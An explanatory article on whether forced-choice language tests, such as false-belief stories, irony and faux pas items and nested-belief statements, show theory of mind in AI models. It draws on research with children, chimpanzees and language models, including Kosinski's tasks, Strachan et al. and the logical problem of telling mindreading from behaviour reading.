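# Can forced-choice language tests show that AI models have theory of mind or pragmatic competence?

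## What forced-choice tests ask, and what is inferred from the answers

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children for decades, and researchers have recently given the same kinds of test to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Much of the evidence comes from forced-choice tasks, in which the answer is one of a few fixed options. Researchers disagree about what a correct choice shows. They also disagree about pragmatic competence, the ability to work out and produce meaning beyond the literal words, because many tests of that ability have the same format.

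### One story in two versions

The best-known test is the false-belief task, a story in which a character misses a change in the world, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. Sean puts the book he has been reading in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen for some food, and while he is out Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. Then Sean returns, wanting to read on. The passage stops at an unfinished sentence, "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the model has to choose between "box" and "basket". The right word is "box", because Sean has no way of knowing that Anna moved the book.

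In the true-belief control, Anna moves the book before Sean goes to the kitchen, and he watches her do it. The people, the containers and the unfinished sentence stay the same, but the right word is now "basket".

A tester needs both versions because a model that always named the first container would get every false-belief story right and every control wrong, while a model that always named the book's real location would do the opposite. For this reason, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, argue that a false-belief score on its own is little evidence of general ability. Trott and colleagues also varied the order in which the passage names the containers and whether the last sentence mentions Sean's thought or only his action ("Sean goes to get the book from the"), producing a balanced set of 192 passages.

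### How a tester reads the choice

The obvious method is to have the model generate text. The tester gives it the passage and records the next word it produces, or asks it directly where Sean thinks the book is.

The other method needs no written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the tester can look up the probabilities of the two candidate words and compare them. The usual score is the log odds:

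log P(start location) − log P(end location)

The start location is where the character left the object (here, the box), and the end location is where the object ended up (the basket). A positive score counts as choosing the box, and a negative score counts as choosing the basket. A model that gets both versions right therefore has a positive score on the false-belief story and a negative score on the control. If a model's vocabulary splits a word into pieces, the tester adds up the log probabilities of the pieces.

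Suppose that after the false-belief story a model gives "box" a probability of 0.60 and "basket" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words. The log odds of "box" over "basket" are ln(0.60/0.20) = +1.10, so the model has chosen the box. After the control it gives "box" 0.10 and "basket" 0.50. The log odds are now ln(0.10/0.50) = −1.61, so it has chosen the basket.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.003 and 0.001 also give +1.10, although a model with those numbers would almost always write some third word. The score can also move in the right direction without the model making the right choice. If the score is +2.0 for the false-belief story and +0.5 for the control, the model has responded to whether Sean saw the move, but it picks the box both times. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports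 both whether each model's log odds shift between the versions and how often their sign is correct.

The two methods can agree closely on stories like Sean's. Trott, Jones and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI has since retired. It was correct on 74.5% of passages when scored by log odds and on 73.4% when it generated the next word itself.

Agreement gets worse when the tester asks a question about a text instead of letting the model continue it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives a grammatical example. A tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote that phrase to the model, ask which word is likely to come next, and compare the probabilities there. Both methods would produce the same numbers if the model could report its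 own predictions perfectly. They produced different numbers for the six models tested, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, and the direct comparison generally gave results as good as the question or better. These were small or early models, and newer ones may well be better at reporting their predictions. Even so, a wrong answer to a question in older studies does not prove that the model lacked the knowledge. Testers often have to rely on questions because a company that sells access to a model need not reveal the model's probabilities.

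### Choosing what a speaker meant

Pragmatic tests usually offer more options. In an irony item from Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, a family is driving on a holiday and the two children, Stefan and Kim, keep fighting in the back seat. Their father says: "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The question is what he wanted to convey, and the model has four answers to choose from:

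- He does not want to listen to the children's arguments (the intended meaning).
- He enjoys hearing them fight (the literal meaning).
- The air conditioning is keeping them cool (a loose association with "pleasant").
- He has remembered his wife's birthday (unrelated).

The prompt numbers the options, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to "1", "2", "3" and "4". Each item appears in five shuffled orders so that a general preference for one number is not mistaken for understanding. Wrong answers are also informative, because picking the literal meaning is a different mistake from picking the answer about the air conditioning.

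Researchers often treat such items as tests of theory of mind as well. The idea is that a listener recognises the irony by considering what the father thinks of the noise and what he wants his children to gather from the remark. That would be mental-state attribution, which means representing what a particular agent believes, wants or intends, and using that representation to answer or act. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses a taxonomy of theory of mind to sort the tests, and it includes non-literal communication as a category alongside intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and beliefs.

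A model could also get the answer without representing the father's state of mind. "Fighting" clashes with "pleasant", and a model that has learned from text that such clashes tend to go with complaints could pick the complaint for that reason. This is cue integration, which means reaching an answer by combining features of the text, such as key verbs, word order or typical story patterns, without representing anyone's mental state. In Sean's story, somebody leaves, an object moves, and the word "thinks" follows. If stories with that pattern usually go on to name the old location, the pattern alone favours "box". The tester records the same choice whether the model used such cues or represented a mental state.

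### Where the false-belief task came from

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Primatologists at first answered no, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but the question led child psychologists to ask when children acquire one. This was hard to test because a child who expects Sean to look for a book in the basket, where it really is, may be thinking only about the book. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a false belief makes a stronger test because the correct prediction then depends on the character's mental state rather than the state of the world.

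Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published such a test in 1983. In the version that Kouwenhoven and colleagues retell, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, Maxi goes out to play, and his mother moves the chocolate to a green one. The test question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate. Wimmer and Perner showed children two sketches of this kind and asked them to point to the answer. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds.

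They also had evidence besides the pointing. Their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, reports that only about 20% of the 4–6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object started, so poor memory does not explain most of the errors. The sketches then continued with the character wanting either to deceive a rival or to help a friend. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search went on, 85% of the time, to say that he would send the rival to the wrong place and the friend to where he believed the object was. This is much better evidence than a single choice, because a child who had only learned to point at the first container would have had no reason to get the lie right.

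In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task so that they could give it to children with autism, and their story about two dolls, Sally and Anne, became the standard version. A failure on it can be hard to interpret, because a child has to follow and remember a fairly complicated sequence of events as well as reason about beliefs. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date just as Sally's belief is, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's mind, so a child who fails this task too probably has some more general difficulty. The control helps researchers avoid reading too much into a failure, but with language models the worry is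 more often about reading too much into a pass.

### From a correct choice to a theory of mind

Anyone who concludes from Sean's story that a model has theory of mind is inferring both that the model chose "box" because it attributed a false belief to Sean and that anything able to attribute a false belief has theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, observe that researchers tend to treat passing the test, attributing a false belief and having theory of mind as the same thing, though they need not be. They draw an analogy with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it reaches for its own forehead on seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot came into view. The robot would pass, but its success would be no evidence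 about whether it recognises itself or whether the test works for children.

Inferences like these depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Multiple choice featured in 40.0% of the benchmarks reviewed.

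A model can choose the right answer without working out what the character believes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Wrong answers can also mislead. Every test requires things besides the ability it targets, such as memory, vocabulary or physical reasoning, and a model may fail on one of these auxiliary demands.

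Going from belief attribution to theory of mind is an inference from a narrow ability to a broader one. If theory of mind is one ability, people who do well on one test of it should tend to do well on the others, and their scores on these tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces these two requirements, convergent and discriminant validity, to work by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. The human evidence is mixed. Trott, Jones and colleagues cite reviews in which different theory-of-mind tests often correlate poorly. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite studies in which false-belief scores are stable on retesting and correlate with real social skills, such as detecting lies. Both could be right, since a test can be stable and useful without measuring a single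 general ability. "This model attributes beliefs" is therefore a safer conclusion than "this model has theory of mind", even if the model chose "box" for the right reason.

A test may also be valid for people but not for models. Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, argued that either such models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people either. Tomer Ullman rejected this dilemma, and Trott, Jones and colleagues call a position like Ullman's differential construct validity. The position seems reasonable, because a model may have read thousands of variations on the story, whereas a five-year-old who passes has not.

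### Same answers or same computation

Some of the disagreement is about what it means to "have" theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish two standards. A person observes an action, A, and arrives at a judgement, M, about the mental state behind it by a mental process f. A model given the same A arrives at M′ by a process f′. The behaviour-matching standard is met if M = M′, meaning that the model gives the answers people give. The computation-matching standard is met if f = f′, meaning that the model reaches its answers by the kind of computation people use.

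A program can meet the behaviour-matching standard without meeting the computation-matching standard. For example, a program that looks up products in a stored table matches people's answers on every problem in the table, but it does not multiply the way people do when they work out a product. Adding each missed problem to the table would raise its score without changing how it gets its answers.

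Hu, Sosa and Ullman favour computation-matching, and think that much of the conflict in the literature arises because one side reports matches in behaviour while the other looks for differences in computation. Their standard is harder to apply, however, because psychologists do not agree on what f is. People may work backwards from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, simulate the other person's decision, or go fairly directly from observable features to a judgement. To the extent that the last account is right, a model that combines cues may resemble people more than its critics think. Applying the standard also requires deciding how similar two processes must be to count as the same. A loose criterion would admit the lookup table, while a strict one could exclude any mind not built like a human one.

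One view is that when a model passes the tests people pass, this is evidence of theory of mind or pragmatic competence, just as it would be for a person. Another is that correct choices show only that the model can combine cues in the text, and that any claim about mental states needs a different kind of evidence. A third view draws on an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. It holds that nearly all the tests measure only literal theory of mind, which means predicting another agent's behaviour, and that functional theory of mind, which means adapting one's own behaviour to that agent, is what should count.

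## The case for taking test success as evidence of theory of mind

People credit one another with theory of mind because of what they say and do. A psychologist cannot watch a child reason about Sean's book, so she judges by the child's answers to the false-belief story and its control. Psychologists have worked this way for forty years, and the studies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite link test scores to real social skills. Anyone who accepts such answers as evidence of theory of mind in a child but not in a language model needs to explain why.

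*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that claims such as "the model is only predicting the next word" need further justification. That phrase describes the model's task, but not what the model has to compute to do it well. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) suggests that the model may have to track mental states, because human writing is full of characters who believe different things. To interpret "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to distinguish between Virginie's belief, Floriane's thought and Akasha's actual mood.

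Another possible explanation is that computers merely follow instructions. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers Chinese messages by following rules, and so seems to understand Chinese without knowing a word of it. Kosinski agrees that this person doesn't understand Chinese, but compares him to a single neuron rather than to a whole network. If every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain were replaced with a tiny room whose operator reproduced that neuron's behaviour exactly, Kosinski thinks the new brain would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind, although none of the operators would. If he is right, rule-following at the lowest level doesn't rule out theory of mind. This doesn't show that language models have it, since they are not replicas of brains, and Kosinski leaves it to the reader to decide whether they have developed far enough to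 have it.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two more reasons for refusing to attribute mental states to models, and find that neither is conclusive. The first is that the models' human-like behaviour is not robust, and the second is that it has some other causal explanation. The case for test success is strongest when a pass is taken as evidence rather than proof. On this view, a pass should raise confidence that a model has theory of mind, and raise it more when the test is hard to pass by other means.

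### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski tried to make his test hard to pass in other ways. He posted his first results in February 2023, revised the tasks after reviewers criticised them, and published the final paper, which covers 11 models and 40 tasks, in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models' training data ended before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have seen the stories.

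Half of the tasks follow the pattern of Sean's book, which psychologists call unexpected transfer. The other half use unexpected contents. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to continue two sentences. In one, which checks that it has followed the story, Sam opens the bag and "can clearly see that it is full of", and the right continuation is "popcorn". In the other, which tests what it predicts about her belief, Sam calls a friend to say "that she has just found a bag full of", and the right continuation is "chocolate". Kosinski did not list these words as options, but he worded the sentences so that the next word would almost always be one of the two.

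Each task also has three true-belief controls. In these, Sam looks inside before she reads the label, or the label correctly says "popcorn", or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag and she believes it. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which gave eight stories with two sentences each to complete. A model solved the task only if it got all 16 right. Someone guessing between the two words would do so once in 65,536 attempts (2 to the power of 16) on average. Simple rules, such as always giving the label as Sam's belief, also fail.

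ChatGPT-4, in its June 2023 version, solved 75% of the tasks: 18 of the 20 on unexpected contents and 12 of the 20 on unexpected transfer. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20%, but would have scored 60% without the controls. The oldest and smallest models solved none.

Kosinski compared these scores with a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children and found that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds. The comparison is rough, and probably understates GPT-4's performance, because the children took other false-belief tests and did not need 16 right answers to earn one point.

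He also reports that the models' scores on the two kinds of task correlate at 0.98, and takes this as a sign that a single ability underlies both. This is weak support, since scores on almost any two language tasks would rise together across models ranging from GPT-1 to GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper includes a more useful check, in which Kosinski scrambled the words of an unexpected-contents story 10,000 times. GPT-3.5 gave the right set of answers for only 3% of the scrambled versions, against 12.5% for random guessing, so its answers depended on more than which words the story contained.

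### Irony, hints and faux pas

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five kinds of test. Each model took each test 15 times in 2023, in separate chats. Follow-up experiments brought the number of human participants to 1,907.

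The human participants typed their answers to all the tests into empty boxes rather than choosing from a list, but the questions about false belief, irony and faux pas have only two sensible answers. The hinting test and the "strange stories" require an explanation, which human graders mark. The table compares each model's performance with that of the human participants.

| Test and question | Form of answer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
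|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: where will the character look? | One of two places | Level | Level | Level |
| Irony: did the speaker believe the remark? | Yes or no | Above | Below | Below |
| Faux pas: did the speaker know? | Yes or no | Below | Below | Above |
| Hinting: what does the speaker mean and want done? | Free text | Above | Level | Below |
| Strange stories: why did the character say something untrue? | Free text | Above | Level | Below |

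GPT-4's free-text results are the most impressive, because it had no options to choose between. It beat people narrowly on hints and clearly on the strange stories, which involve lies, misunderstandings and manipulation. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for every test that was already public, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals, so it was probably not just repeating answers from its training text. They consider this check convincing for the free-text tests but weaker for false belief and faux pas, where the new stories keep the old structure, which a model may have learned.

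In a faux pas story, somebody says something hurtful without realising it. For example, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The scored question asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no in every story of this kind. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but often answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. The GPT models said that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, got every item right in all but one of its runs.

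GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa didn't know. It might also have considered that she didn't know without ranking this explanation above the others, or ranked it highest without saying so. To find out, Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which suggests that it had earlier avoided committing to an answer. But a model that always answered "didn't know" would also have got every item right.

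They therefore wrote stories in which the right answer varied. In one, Michael, who was awkward at school and wrote poetry, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion. Depending on the version, she tells him she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there, asks him where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests she hasn't recognised him, the second gives no clue, and the third suggests she has.

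GPT-4's answers moved in the right direction in both cases, as did those of 900 people. When the remark gave no clue, GPT-4 declined to choose in 42 of 90 responses. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish reliably between remarks that gave no clue and remarks that implied knowledge. It also reported that someone had said something offensive in every story, including those in which a character only asked for the bar. Its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a bias towards assuming ignorance.

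These results partly support taking test success as evidence, since a better version of the test revealed an ability that GPT-4's low score had hidden. But LLaMA2's high score shows that even a perfect result is very weak evidence when the right answer is always the same.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, studied reasoning about nested mental states. A statement's order is the number of mental states it contains, so "I think you believe" is second-order. Children can usually follow second-order statements at four or five, and most adults can follow at least five orders. The test has seven short stories, each with 20 statements to mark as true or false. Half of the 140 statements describe mental states, from second to sixth order. The other half describe facts, are about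 as complex, and check that the respondent has followed the story.

The paper came out in January 2026, but its GPT-4 data date from January 2024. GPT-4 marked 89% of the mental-state statements correctly, compared with 90% for people and 84% for Google's Flan-PaLM. Another Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to every statement and scored 50%, because half of them are true.

GPT-4 scored 93% on sixth-order statements, and people scored 82%. Street and colleagues describe this as exceeding adult performance, but they found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people scored 98% and GPT-4 scored 82%. Each order has only 14 statements, so a few unusual ones could produce gaps of this size.

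GPT-4's result also looks more impressive because the human score of 90% comes from majority verdicts. Each participant judged a single statement, and Street and colleagues combined the 29,259 responses into one verdict per statement. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, this method would give a human score of 100%. A typical adult judging all the statements alone would probably score below 90%.

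Street and colleagues accept that a model might reach such answers without theory of mind, for instance by exploiting statistical shortcuts. They also argue that reasoning differently from people should not disqualify a model if its process is general and robust enough. This condition is sensible, and experimenters can test it by checking whether success carries over to new wordings and different kinds of task.

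### Where scores stood in January 2026

The models in these studies are now several generations old. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025 on 46 types of task, with more than 8,000 items in Chinese and English. Every question has four options, and each model answered it five times with the options in different orders. Llama-2 models scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On the types of task that earlier benchmarks included, most questions had an average accuracy of 90–100% across all models, so these tasks do little to distinguish good models from one another.

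The models did much worse on questions about what another person perceives, which often require imagining a scene from that person's position. Median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so something about the wrong options must often have led the models to choose them. A person who could interpret irony but could not work out what someone across the table sees would be very unusual. The failure may have more to do with spatial reasoning than with theory of mind, in which case spatial reasoning is an auxiliary demand of the test. Even so, the failure is a reason not to treat a high overall score as evidence of a human-like set of abilities.

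Tong and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to help write the test by expanding their hand-written examples. They revised or discarded items where its answer differed from the human annotators'. This may have raised GPT-5.1's score, but it can hardly explain why Qwen3-Max did about as well.

### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski argues that either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people. In an early version of his paper, he reasoned that if the models pass without attributing beliefs, they must be using unknown patterns in language. Psychologists could then no longer be sure that people don't do the same, and would have to re-examine decades of research.

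Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed that small changes to Kosinski's stories made GPT-3.5 fail, but he argues that even a model that passed every test would not force this choice. People judge minds by what they know of how a behaviour came about, as well as by the behaviour itself. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not a recording that says the same thing to every passer-by.

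Hu, Sosa and Ullman give a clearer example by imagining a robot programmed to pass the mirror test. Their example avoids the same dilemma because the robot passes by following a rule that we have no reason to think people use.

As a matter of logic, this reply works. How much a pass is worth depends on how often a respondent without theory of mind would pass. In terms of probability, a pass multiplies the odds that the respondent has theory of mind by

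P(pass | theory of mind) / P(pass | no theory of mind)

A test can be good evidence of theory of mind in children but poor evidence of it in models. Suppose 90% of children with theory of mind pass a test and 10% of those without it do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a child has theory of mind by 9. If a model with theory of mind also had a 90% chance of passing, but a model without it had a 60% chance because it had read thousands of similar stories, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

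But the robot does not show that models are in this position. The robot passes by following a rule that an engineer wrote. Nobody is known to have written a rule for false-belief stories into GPT-4. A rule that handled Kosinski's controls would have to take account of whether Sam looked in the bag, whether anyone told her what was in it and whether the label was right. The more such conditions a rule includes, the closer it comes to tracking what Sam knows. Sceptics still have to identify the shortcut, or find stories on which a model using it would fail.

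Part of Kosinski's challenge to psychology also still holds. If ordinary writing contains patterns that give away the answers, adults who read a lot could be using them too. This is a fair concern about written tests of irony or nested beliefs, but not a serious one about a test in which a preschooler points at a picture.

Kosinski's February 2024 revision omits the dilemma and answers the critics more cautiously. He objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, which is little evidence of how often models fail. He adds that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent, and that a failure may have an unrelated cause. For example, a model that gets a story about a transparent bag wrong may not understand transparency. Kosinski acknowledges that correct answers can also have unrelated causes. He accepts that memory of similar stories, luck and unknown language patterns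 probably explain some of them, and suggests that tracking mental states may explain others. The abstract of the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, has "ToM-like ability" where the preprint had "ToM". Pang, Pang and colleagues replied in a 2025 letter to the same journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, that success on isolated tasks is still not sufficient evidence.

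## The case that correct choices show only the combining of cues

Pang and colleagues were applying to language models an objection that researchers on animal minds have argued over since 1978. For stories like Sean's, the objection has three steps:

1. A forced-choice item allows only a few answers. In Sean's story there are two, "box" and "basket".
2. Some function of the surface cues in the text gives the same answers as attributing a belief to Sean would.
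3. Correct answers therefore can't tell a tester whether a model uses that function or attributes a belief.

The conclusion is about the evidence and leaves open whether the model has theory of mind. It differs from what Trott, Jones and colleagues call axiomatic rejection, the view that language models cannot reason about minds because of what they are, for instance because they have no body or social life. No test result could count against that view, but the argument from cues could be refuted if a model gave the right answers on a test where the cues pointed to the wrong ones.

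Most of the difficulty is in the second step, since a sceptic has to say which cues would produce the correct choices. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions a very simple rule, which is to presume that the protagonist will make a mistake. That rule fails the true-belief control. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, discusses a longer rule that Josef Perner wrote out. If a person watches an object go into one place, doesn't watch it move to another, and then has to get it, the person will go to the first place. This rule refers to looking, objects and places but not to beliefs, and it gives the correct answer for Sean's story. With the obvious counterpart for people who do watch the move, it also gives the correct answer for the control.

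*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that spurious correlations alone can produce accuracy as high as 99% on theory-of-mind tasks. Questions about belief were more vulnerable than questions about intention, because a respondent can often answer them just by tracking where things are. The finding shows that some tests have shortcuts, but it does not show that GPT-4 used one on Kosinski's tasks, whose controls block the simpler rules.

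### What twenty correct answers are worth

The odds calculation for a single pass extends to a run of correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that attributes beliefs gets 95% of ordinary false-belief items right, and that a model that integrates cues gets 90% right. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of attribution by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Twenty correct answers out of twenty give

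(0.95 / 0.90)^20 ≈ 2.9

A perfect score therefore favours attribution by only about 3 to 1. A tester who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should end up about 75% confident in attribution.

Now suppose the tester writes five items on which the cues point the wrong way. Sean might stay in the room but fall asleep before Anna moves the book, so that a model relying on somebody leaving would choose "basket". If the model that attributes beliefs still gets 95% of these right and the model that integrates cues gets only 20%, five correct answers give

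(0.95 / 0.20)^5 ≈ 2,400

These five answers are far stronger evidence than the other twenty. A wrong answer on one of these items also favours cue integration more strongly, by 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 on an ordinary item.

Both calculations multiply the ratios together, which is valid only if the items are independent. This means that once we know which process the model uses, knowing its answer to one item doesn't help us predict its answer to the next. Items built from one template break this condition. If twenty stories differ only in their names, objects and containers, a cue that works in the first will probably work in all of them. In the extreme case, the twenty answers provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.06. Five sleeping-Sean stories written to one pattern could likewise give a ratio of 4.75 to 1 instead of 2,400 to 1. The correct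 ratio usually lies between these extremes, and a tester can't calculate it without knowing how similarly the model processes the items.

The same point applies to Kosinski's requirement of 16 correct completions. A respondent who guessed each word separately would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of meeting it. But a model with a rule about labels and looking isn't guessing, and if its rule works for a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", it will also work when Kosinski swaps the two words.

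### A chimpanzee's choice of photographs

The study that gave theory of mind its name was a forced-choice test. Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas hung out of reach overhead in one tape and lay outside the bars in another. In the other two, a box blocked his way, and in one of these it was loaded with cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room to avoid influencing her. One photograph showed a solution to the man's problem, such as him stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell.

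She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, which would be very unlikely if she had been guessing on each one. But all three errors came from the problem with the cement blocks, so the trials were not independent. If we count each problem once, she reliably solved three out of four, and someone tossing a coin for each problem would do at least that well 5 times in 16. Counting this way is too harsh, because the pairs of photographs varied between trials, but treating the 24 trials as independent would be too generous.

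Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man, but they also considered simpler explanations. She could not have been matching objects in the photographs to objects on the screen, because every object appeared in every scene. Association was harder to rule out, because Sarah had solved somewhat similar problems in her own life and might have picked whichever photograph completed a familiar sequence. They accepted that this experiment could not settle the matter.

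In further tests, Sarah saw a man shivering beside a heater that had gone out, and had to choose between an unlit paper wick, a burning one and a burnt-out one. She made one error in twelve choices across four such problems. She must have known something about heaters, but she had often watched her trainers light one, so her memory of that sequence could still explain her choice.

In a reply, *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) asked why Sarah could not have predicted the man's behaviour by "purely behavioural computations". He answered that we should credit her with beliefs about the man's beliefs only if those computations would be much more complicated. He suggested varying what the man knew about the particular situation, for instance by letting Sarah see someone turn a key while the man wasn't looking. He also doubted that anyone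 knew what Sarah took her task to be. She might have been predicting what the man would do, or choosing what she wanted to happen to him.

Daniel Dennett and others proposed tests of false belief for similar reasons, since the state of the world is a poor guide to what someone will do when their belief about it is false. According to Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016), Dennett wanted a natural and ideally nonverbal test rather than a child answering an experimenter's questions. His example was children at a Punch and Judy show, who know that Judy isn't in the box and squeal with delight as Punch throws it around believing that she is. The standard task kept Dennett's logic but measured a choice between two places instead of a spontaneous reaction.

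### The logical problem

In later experiments, chimpanzees had to compete. *Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) discusses one in which an experimenter hid food between a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one. The low-ranking animal was more willing to go for the food if its rival had not watched it being hidden. It may have reasoned that the rival didn't know where the food was. It could also have followed a rule about behaviour: avoid food that was hidden while a dominant animal was present and facing it.

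Nor did it help to replace the dominant animal that had watched, Joe, with another, Mary, who had not. The low-ranking chimpanzee could simply expect Joe to go for the food, because he was there and facing it, and not expect this of Mary. Povinelli and Vonk think that any experiment of this kind has the same flaw, since an animal has to judge what others have seen from their observable behaviour. The same observations could lead it straight to a prediction. Elliott Sober's diagram of the two hypotheses, which *Snipping or Editing?* reproduces, makes the difference easy to see. D is the dominant animal and S is the subordinate one:

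- Mindreading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's mind → S's behaviour
- Behaviour reading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's behaviour

An experimenter can add a control to rule out one behavioural rule, but a sceptic can always suggest another rule that fits the new result. Povinelli and Vonk concluded that "control will chase control with no end in sight", a difficulty philosophers call the logical problem.

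They did propose a test meant to avoid this criticism. A chimpanzee tries on a red bucket, which leaves her in darkness, and a blue one that she can see through. She then meets two people wearing these buckets for the first time and can beg from either. If she begs from the person in blue, she can't be relying on how people in such buckets usually behave, because she has never watched any. Andrews replies in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that the same criticism applies to this test. The chimpanzee might, for example, have learned that she could do very little in the red bucket and expect the same of anyone else wearing it, without thinking about what they can see.

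Great apes have since passed a related test. Discover Wildlife reports that apes that had learned a barrier was see-through expected an actor to behave as though he had seen through it. Looking back after twenty years, Povinelli still holds that current methods cannot solve the problem. By contrast, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded from several kinds of experiment that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, though there was then no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

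A similar problem arises with language models. A tester can't have a text-only model try on a bucket. The model can learn what Sean believes only from words, and a sceptic can always suppose that those words led directly to the answer. But anyone who dismissed every result for that reason would also have to dismiss all written tests of people.

The philosopher Marta Halina offers a more useful response, and Trott and colleagues recommend her approach for models. Closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head look very different, but they all prevent seeing. An animal that treats them alike is more likely to have some idea of not seeing than an animal that responds to only one of them. A single experiment can't show this, and neither can twenty stories that all use the same situation, such as somebody leaving the room.

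### Two reasons to abandon the false-belief task

The developmental psychologists Bloom and German argued in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000) that passing the task requires other abilities besides theory of mind, and that the task tests only part of what theory of mind involves.

Their first reason rests partly on tasks that make demands similar to those of the false-belief task without involving beliefs. In one, an experimenter puts a marble in a box, hides the box and a basket behind a screen, and sets out copies of both in front. The experimenter then puts a second marble in the copy of the box and moves it to the copy of the basket. Three-year-olds tend to answer wrongly when asked where the marble behind the screen is. They also fail the false-belief task, but their errors on the marble task suggest that they may have trouble setting aside what they can see, whatever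 they understand about beliefs. Older autistic children pass the marble task but fail the false-belief task, which is better evidence of a specific difficulty with beliefs.

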